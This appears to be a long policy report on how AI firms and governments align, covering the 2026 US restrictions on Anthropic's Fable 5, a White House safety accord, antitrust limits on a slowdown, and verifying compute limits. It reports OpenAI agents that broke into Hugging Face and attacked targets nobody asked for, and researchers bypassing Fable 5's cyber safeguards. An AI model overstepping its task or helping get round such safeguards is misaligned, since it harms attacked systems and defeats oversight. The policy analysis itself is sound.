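Anthropic trains its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and all three have invested in it. It has sold its models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

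### How far firms behave like states

Firms fear dependence for much the same reason states do. A start-up that rents all its computing power from one cloud company has few options if the terms get worse. Firms also balance against a dominant rival. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly $10 billion, gave it privileged access to the best-known AI models. By the end of that year, Amazon and Google had together promised about $6 billion to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

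Firms can commit themselves for longer than states can because courts enforce their promises. A company that breaks a cloud contract may owe billions, while a government that leaves Pax Silica owes nothing. Firms can also buy all or part of one another. Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report while it was OpenAI's largest investor, a position with no real equivalent in diplomacy.

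The biggest difference is that governments can give firms orders. In June 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). A firm may therefore change sides because of a competitor's threat, the hope of profit or government pressure, and it is often hard to tell which mattered most.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

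Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, put in $1 billion and became its only cloud provider. The two loosened this arrangement in stages:

- In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity. This let OpenAI build data centres with Oracle and others.
- In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too. It came out of OpenAI's restructuring with about 27% of the company, rights to its technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
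- In April 2026 they agreed that Microsoft's rights would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud.

Microsoft was meanwhile adding Anthropic's models to its office software, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

Profit explains most of the change in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build, and it wanted to reach customers who use Amazon's cloud. Fear of dependence also played a part. Microsoft had built its AI products on OpenAI's models, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to Microsoft. Governments had little to do with the change. The result is closer to hedging than to realignment, since each company kept the other as a major partner. Contracts probably slowed the change, because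 each side could demand payment for every right it gave up.

### G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. It used equipment from Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology firms while working with OpenAI and the American chip designer Cerebras. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to much of the Middle East. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. In January 2024 the chairman of a US congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42, and by February G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

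Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, taking a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a security assurance agreement worked out with the US and UAE governments. G42 has stayed on the American side since then. It is building the Stargate project's data centres in Abu Dhabi, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared it to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

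G42's shift is bandwagoning for profit, but government pressure best explains the timing. The American offer would have been attractive earlier, and G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers only when keeping them threatened its access to American chips. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a sudden realignment, but G42 already had American partners, so it stopped hedging rather than switching sides.

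### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

In April 2026 Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, once Germany's main hope for a domestic rival to OpenAI. Cohere was much larger, and its shareholders were reportedly to own about 90% of the combined company. The Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind Lidl and a major backer of Aleph Alpha, promised about $600 million in financing. The Canadian and German governments, which had signed a declaration on AI cooperation two months earlier, welcomed the deal.

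Profit explains this deal between two middle-power firms better than a wish to balance against the American giants does. The fear of depending on American AI belonged mostly to their customers, the ministries, banks and manufacturers, and the two firms saw a market in it. The governments encouraged the deal as future customers. The deal also reduces dependence only partly, because a German ministry that switches to Cohere no longer needs an American model but still relies on chips of American design to run the new one.

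### Nvidia

Nvidia has tried to sell to both sides. Sales to China brought in $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, about 13% of Nvidia's revenue. The United States banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022, so Nvidia designed a slower version. The United States banned that version a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which was even slower. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and cancelled orders.

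The administration reversed itself that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Trump approved a better chip, the H200, in December 2025 for a 25% share, but Chinese orders were still few in November 2026.

Nvidia kept trying to sell chips in China because the sales were profitable. Huang also argues that if Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for Huawei's and build up a rival that could later compete worldwide. Orders from Washington and Beijing explain nearly everything else. Nvidia never changed sides, but each government made it harder for the company to do business with both countries.

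### Can rival laboratories unite?

The four cases are about firms choosing partners for business, but in 2026 the leading American laboratories faced the question of whether fear of their own technology could bring them together. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but noted that no single laboratory could risk going first.

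On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive did go first, at least in words. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since the summer. And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

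1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This resembles Granovetter's threshold model, because each endorsement made the next one less risky. Endorsements require little sacrifice, though. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the effort was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Altman did offer a greater sacrifice when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work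 to do.

China limits how far such a pact can go. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is six months and both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the Americans halve their pace, the Chinese catch up after 12 months, in which the Americans have made six months' progress. If they slow by only a fifth, the Chinese need 30 months, and the Americans make 24 months' progress. Either way, the Americans gain six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which on these assumptions would require China to slow down too. The estimate is too pessimistic if Chinese laboratories advance partly by copying American ones, since an American slowdown would then slow them as well.

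### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pitched the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

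*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord asks of each company. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they try to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them independently, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

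Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord leaves open whether its steps might later become law. It also doesn't limit the pace of development, as Amodei's second step was meant to do. Huang's signature is telling because Parekh reports that he had rejected a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay appeared.

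Each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board review. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also choose their own auditors, so a company could look for a lenient one.

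The accord created a coalition that is easy to leave, but it is still more than the companies had before. Once several of them publish audits, any company that refuses will have to explain why to customers, investors and recruits. Amodei calls this kind of pressure a "race to the top", and Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is some evidence of it.

### Competition law and commercial rivalry

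American law allows a company to slow down by itself or to copy a rival's safety practice. But an agreement among competitors to slow down could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, harming paying subscribers.

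*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) shows that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI's joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic was by then some weeks old. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not have to. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

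Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has argued that this uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety, especially a coordinated pause. But most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. Some recalled that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. They preferred official guidance, such as a Justice Department letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

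The experts are probably right about a broad exemption, but guidance would solve less than they suggest. A letter from the Justice Department does not stop consumers from suing, and consumers brought this case. A law that set the pace for every company would be safer, because companies following it would not need to agree with each other. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation along these lines, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

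Commercial rivalry may be a harder obstacle to a slowdown than antitrust law. If a court found that a slowdown had cost subscribers $2 billion, the law would triple the damages to $6 billion. With a 5% chance of losing the case, the expected cost would be $300 million, which companies of this size can bear. Losing the lead in AI could cost far more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for restraint, so a slowdown might protect its position.

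That is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the terms, but the danger is still real. Airlines compete hard on price and routes but share information about accidents, because a crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI labs have a similar interest in common safety tests. Limiting the pace of AI development is more like airlines agreeing to fly fewer planes, and each company would watch the others for cheating.

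### How firms and governments move each other

A firm's choice of supplier can influence which countries its government sides with. G42, the main AI company in the Emirates, broke with Huawei about two years before the country joined Pax Silica. By the time the Emirates joined, G42 depended on American chips, and a quarrel with Washington would have been expensive. But G42 moved further from China than the state did. The Emirates still trades heavily with China and has Huawei equipment in its mobile networks.

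Firms can also influence their own government's foreign policy. Huang's lobbying helped loosen American controls on China when many in Congress wanted to tighten them. In other cases, governments influenced firms. Canada and Germany had declared their interest in working together before Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed to, and Beijing pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei by discouraging them from buying Nvidia chips, whether or not they preferred Huawei's.

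The slowdown debate could have the largest effect of this kind. American laboratories that promise one another restraint have a commercial reason to want China restrained too, and in his third step Amodei asks Washington to seek that. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the agreements he wants, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thinks most feasible, to a speed limit on self-improving AI, which he thinks hardest. He also wants to keep the export controls on chips. If the companies began to lose their lead because of their restraint, they might press Washington to tighten those controls or to settle with Beijing, and the two policies would put opposite pressures on America's allies.

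## Compute and model access when partners change sides

A country that falls out with its AI supplier may lose access within hours or keep most of what it has for years, depending mainly on who holds the machines and the model. Compute-sharing deals, which give a partner chips, data-centre capacity or access to models it does not control, take five main forms.

### Five kinds of deal

| Deal | Who can end it | How fast | What the partner keeps |
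|---|---|---|---|
| Bought chips | The seller's government, by stopping new deliveries | Days for new orders; installed chips keep working | The chips, until they wear out or lose software support |
| Foreign-owned data centre on the partner's soil | The owner, the owner's government or the host | Hours, if the owner can shut it down remotely | Buildings and power lines, and perhaps machines it cannot run |
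| Rented cloud capacity | The provider or its government | Hours to weeks | Copies of its own data and software |
| Shared public supercomputer | The host country, or the members together | Usually the next round of computing time | Its results, its trained staff and any share that its contract protects |
| Access to a closed model | The developer or its government | Minutes to hours | Saved answers |

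Buying chips gives a country the most protection, but the United States can still restrict how the owner uses them. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 American rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies also covers later changes of use, even by an owner who had no part in the original sale. A Malaysian company that bought chips to serve local banks would need an American licence before renting a large share of them to a Chinese firm. Washington cannot easily switch those chips off, so its main leverage is refusing to sell more.

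A foreign-owned data centre gives both sides something to lose. The owner controls the software, while the host controls the electricity, the land and the courts. A government that seized the building might find encrypted disks and machines it had no licence to run, but the owner would lose an asset worth billions.

Renters have much less to bargain with. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services within days, although Nayara had paid for them and Indian law did not require the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

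Members tend to be slower to leave shared supercomputers because they have paid for them. The EU and a group of European countries jointly funded LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, in return for computing time. Switzerland lost its place in the EU's supercomputing body in 2021, after talks on a wider treaty collapsed, but Swiss scientists kept the time on LUMI that their government had funded.

### The hold-up problem

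A supplier can benefit from a partner's dependence without cutting it off. Before a deal, the buyer can choose among several suppliers. Once it has written its software and trained its staff around one of them, leaving is expensive, and the supplier can use that to demand new terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Their standard example is a power station built next to a coal mine. The station must buy from that mine or pay to haul coal from far away. Paul Joskow found in 1987 that American power stations in this position signed much longer coal contracts than stations with a choice of suppliers.

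Suppose that a government pays cloud company A $200 million a year and has five years left to run. Company B would charge $220 million. Switching would cost $300 million for new software, training and moving data. If A cut off service before the move was complete, the disruption would cost another $180 million. The most that A can extract is

H = T(c₂ − c₁) + S + L

where T is the number of years left, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly prices of A and B, S is the cost of switching and L is the loss from disruption. Here H is 5 × 20 + 300 + 180, or $580 million. A could raise its price from $200 million to $316 million a year before the government would do better to leave. At the start, when the government had not yet built anything, A could have charged at most $220 million.

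The demand could be for something other than money, such as dropping a Chinese supplier or adopting American export rules. The government might accept if complying would cost it less than $580 million.

A company that supplies compute or models has reasons not to exploit a customer's dependence too far. If it misjudged, it would lose that customer's business, and other customers would notice. The company's own government has fewer such reasons because it does not lose the sales. Political hold-up is therefore harder to predict than commercial hold-up, and a contract with the company offers little protection against it.

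### The model restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

The US government ended access to both three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain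 why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic later said the government had been alarmed by the work of researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

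#### Was it an export?

American export law had not previously treated using a model over the internet as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the Commerce Department's website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

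Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to the whole world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd and doubts that a user who types a question and receives an answer has obtained the model's technology. The government's best argument is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software when a foreigner receives it inside the United States, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

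An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, before the case could resolve much. The November chip rule also removed the export category for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Individual letters like Lutnick's are therefore the most likely tool for restricting a model at short notice.

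#### How allies reacted

On 14 June, two days before the G7 summit's main talks in France, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney warned against relying on a single supplier. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify.

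The European Commission said the same day that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", though he welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous, and promised more money for French AI, according to Newsday (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to negotiate with the White House over a product it wanted from a private company.

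At the summit, leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Such a scheme would have given Washington a list from which it could later remove names.

#### What came back, and what did not

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let certain American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The letter's stated reason was that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

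By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The episode looks more like a hold-up than anything that happened to the allies, since Anthropic had already launched the product and lost its income from it during the talks. The changes may also have been good safety policy. Anthropic had said from the start that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open legal process.

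Allies did not regain full access when the controls ended. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been negotiating for Mythos since late May. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it received Mythos 5 only in September, without the newer version 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, reportedly did not get 5.1 either. Meanwhile, OpenAI, which had received no such order, had agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Informal pressure on developers can therefore limit foreign access without any rule that an ally could challenge.

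No country had changed sides in June, but Canada and Britain lost access to the models on the same evening as everyone else because the order did not distinguish allies from rivals. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). If they had reviewed it, they might well have pointed out the effect on allies before it went out.

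### Tarapur: a fuel contract and a new law

The United States had changed the terms of supply for a strategic technology before. In 1963 it agreed to help India build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and to supply its fuel for 30 years (ThePrint). India accepted international inspection of the station under an agreement that took effect in January 1971 (International Atomic Energy Agency, *INFCIRC/154*).

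In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. The United States had told India four years earlier that it must not use American materials for explosives.

The United States then took years to stop supplying fuel to Tarapur. Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978, and shipments had already run late while it debated the bill, according to a statement to the Parliament of India (1978). The act gave countries two years to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. After that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to refuse fuel to those that had not, although the president could overrule it and Congress could then overrule the president. American fuel still went to Tarapur in March 1979.

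India refused to open its other facilities, and in 1980 the commission rejected licences for 38 tons of fuel. Senate hearings that June showed how badly the decision divided American officials (U.S. Senate, 1980). Senator John Glenn thought it would be extremely difficult to refuse any other country once this shipment went ahead. President Jimmy Carter approved the shipment anyway and telephoned senators to save it, and the Senate let it through by 48 to 46. The dispute ended in 1982, when Washington agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. According to Business India (1993), the arrangement lasted ten years. China then sold India fuel for Tarapur.

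#### How each government reread its promise

India argued that it had promised inspections only at Tarapur and that the United States owed it fuel until 1993. The 1963 agreement had not changed, but every shipment needed an American export licence, and Congress had added a condition for granting one. Officials also disagreed about what the new law meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that the executive branch seemed to have moved away from its position in 1978, when the State Department's Joseph Nye told Congress that a country would need inspections at all its peaceful facilities within two years.

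Both supply arrangements were vulnerable because they depended on a government licence. Anthropic had contracts with its foreign customers but needed the government's permission to fulfil them. The Tarapur condition, however, came from a public law that gave two years' notice, and three branches of the American state argued over how to apply it. In 2026 one department reinterpreted an existing regulation and gave Anthropic no notice.

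India also had leverage. Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India maintained that it could use this as it liked if American supplies stopped. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that the plutonium was "a kind of hostage". The French deal avoided that confrontation. A foreign customer of Fable 5 had no similar leverage, because it had only the answers it had already received and nothing that the United States wanted.

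### Remedies

#### Stockpiles and portable workloads

A stockpile works well for uranium, which keeps for decades. Chips lose value much faster because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. If they lose 30% of their value a year, a $1 billion reserve costs $300 million in its first year even if nobody needs it. It makes more sense to install spare chips and use them for research or other work that can stop in an emergency.

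Portable workloads are programs and data that can move to another provider with little rewriting. In the cloud example, suppose the government spends $60 million on open formats and a tested backup. Switching then costs $100 million instead of $300 million and causes no disruption, so the most that company A can extract falls by $380 million, from $580 million to $200 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance that A would demand the full amount is above 60/380, or about 16%.

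If A and B are both American and the threat comes from Washington, switching between them doesn't help. If the only supplier outside American control charges $350 million a year, the most that Washington can extract from an unprepared customer is $1.23 billion (5 × 150 + 300 + 180, in millions). A backup helps most when it runs in another jurisdiction or uses a model that the government has already downloaded. Openly available models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, which matters little for translating tax forms but could matter a great deal for finding flaws in a power grid's software.

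#### Mutual dependence

American AI depends on machines, materials and memory chips from European, Japanese and South Korean companies, so a cut-off could hurt both sides. Brookings advises middle powers to make this interdependence more visible but not to treat it as a means of pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. This advice is sensible in normal times, but Washington will take account of these supplies only if it believes a government might one day withhold them, so they work partly as a threat even if nobody says so.

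Countries that host large American data centres have similar leverage. If the United States cut off the United Arab Emirates, American companies could lose capacity there that they use themselves.

#### Pooled projects

In November 2025, seven research institutes from Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden proposed that middle powers build advanced models together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that these countries can still afford to train a leading model if they combine their computers, researchers and data, but that "the window is closing". It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many researchers the plan could draw on, because it includes people who were born in France or India and now work in California.

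Several smaller projects already exist:

- The European Commission opened a tender on 30 July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. It offers up to €10 billion of public money and hopes for at least €20 billion from investors. The first should open around mid-2028.
- Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories. It plans a general model for around 2028 and one for robots around 2030.
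- The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha gives Canada and Germany a joint supplier of models.

The usual objection is scale. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. The European programme totals about $35 billion over several years, or about 5% of that. Brookings thinks a serious effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national schemes could plausibly provide tens of billions.

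How much this matters depends on the purpose of the pool. The blueprint calls for models that compete with the best, and the gap is probably too wide for that. Insurance against a cut-off costs less, because a country needs only a decent model and enough machines to run it to keep its hospitals and tax offices working.

Noetra would only partly protect Japan in a dispute with Washington. Its cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and a dispute could stop deliveries, so the project is most vulnerable now, before the chips arrive. If the chips are already in Japan when a dispute begins, Noetra could keep training and running its models for several years. That is far better than depending on a foreign model that can be cut off overnight.

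Pools can also break up from inside. Washington could offer one member better chips for leaving, and Brookings expects it to threaten to impose licence conditions if a group looks too independent. Brookings proposes that members get access in proportion to what they contribute, that large decisions need more than a simple majority, and that nobody may divert shared assets to outside partners. It also recommends binding orders from governments. EU governments alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Airbus had such orders from the start. Gaia-X, a European plan for a shared cloud, had a standards association but little capital and no product, and it never produced a rival to the American providers.

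### A joint US–China laboratory

Rivals could also share computing power directly. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that this would be the best way to end the AI race. They say disarmament treaties work for missiles because a country that builds fewer can spend the money on something useful, but a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up new medicines and economic growth.

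A model differs from a missile in another way, because anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing. If the leader gave each new model to its rival, neither could gain a decisive advantage. But neither would trust the other not to keep a better model hidden. Goldstein and Salib therefore want a shared laboratory that is the best in the world, so that anything hidden would be worse:

1. A leading American laboratory and a leading Chinese one would merge. They give OpenAI and DeepSeek as an example.
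2. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it.
3. It would train one basic model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.
4. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

If the joint laboratory worked, neither country would have to fear falling behind, or have a reason to attack the other's data centres to prevent it. The laboratory could also take more time over safety, because nobody would be racing to catch up with it. But this depends on the laboratory being the best, and American companies already spend far more on AI than any joint project has ever received. Washington would have to bring most of them into the laboratory or hold them back. If the Chinese government saw several strong American laboratories still working outside the project, it would have good reason to suspect that it was getting second-rate models.

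#### If relations break down

Goldstein and Salib do not say how the partners would divide the laboratory if they quarrelled. The model would be the easiest part to divide, since each country could take a complete copy. The researchers would take home what they had learned. Chips cannot be copied, so each country would keep the ones on its own soil, and if there were only one training centre, the host would keep them all. Two centres would be fairer, but would probably make training slower and more expensive.

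If the United States and China had equal computing power on the day of the split, it would not stay equal. If each left with 100 units, and the United States then doubled its stock every year while China's grew by 50% a year, the United States would have 400 units after two years and China 225. China would have to worry about this from the start, because American firms design the best chips and Washington controls their export.

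American critics would worry that if the United States contributed the stronger methods, it could not take them back, whereas it could resume chip controls in a day. Both countries might also be most tempted to leave just after a breakthrough, when each had a copy of the new model and the one with more chips could make more use of it.

Space projects offer some evidence of what happens to shared assets when partners fall out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Russia kept running the International Space Station together. The Russian section provides most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit and the American section most of its electricity, so neither country could easily run the station alone. The European Space Agency ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover that was almost ready to launch. This left the rover without its Russian rocket and landing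 craft, and Europe now plans to launch it in 2028.

A joint laboratory designed like the International Space Station, with each country running a part the other needed, would be harder to abandon but would leave both with less if it failed. Keeping a full copy of everything in each country would reduce the damage from a break-up, but it would also make leaving easier, since either country could continue the work alone. Governments that distrust each other would probably insist on full copies.

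For now, even a small version would need an American licence, because it would exceed the November rule's threshold for computing power provided to Chinese companies.

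## Verifying AI limits when the coalition behind them changes

Rivals that would never merge their laboratories might still accept limits on their own work if each could verify that the other was complying. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 would not be enough, because each government would report only on itself. To verify compliance, governments can use their intelligence agencies, inspect one another's sites, rely on an international body such as the IAEA, or put monitoring devices in or beside the chips. All of these methods depend on the coalition behind the agreement, some far more than others.

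Most proposals limit the amount of computing used to train a model, because chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

### What there is to check

A secret project needs chips, so counting them is a natural first step. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and asks at what size of data centre each method would stop working. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and the others belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for,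 enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each.

Satellites can find large data centres because chips give off heat. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers that buildings of that size rarely have. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. That is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government can hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could then rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

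Electricity records help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. Unusual power use is therefore a reason to visit a building, but it cannot prove what is inside.

The hardest thing to check is what the chips are doing. An agreement may allow running an existing model for customers but not training a new one, and both happen on the same machines. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. If neither method is convincing, they can have the machines switched off, which is much easier to confirm.

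### Which methods work today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking large AI projects: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using the last three with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress.

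*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure tracking devices for chips were at least two years away, so verification depends on physical inspection for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that most of the tools best suited to a treaty still need research, and that the tools governments could use immediately have limited value for a treaty. Verifying an agreement signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, spies, and employees willing to talk.

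Delay also makes verification harder. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the project would need fewer than 1,000 chips in about 15 months.

### What each method needs from the coalition

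| Method | Ready in 2026? | Whose help it needs | What happens if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Yes, with gaps for older and smuggled chips | The states that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines | The count of new chips becomes less certain |
| Satellite images | Yes, for sites of about 10,000 H100s or more | Any member with good satellites | The others lose its images but can take their own |
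| Electricity records | Yes, as a supporting clue | Power companies in the inspected state | The records stop |
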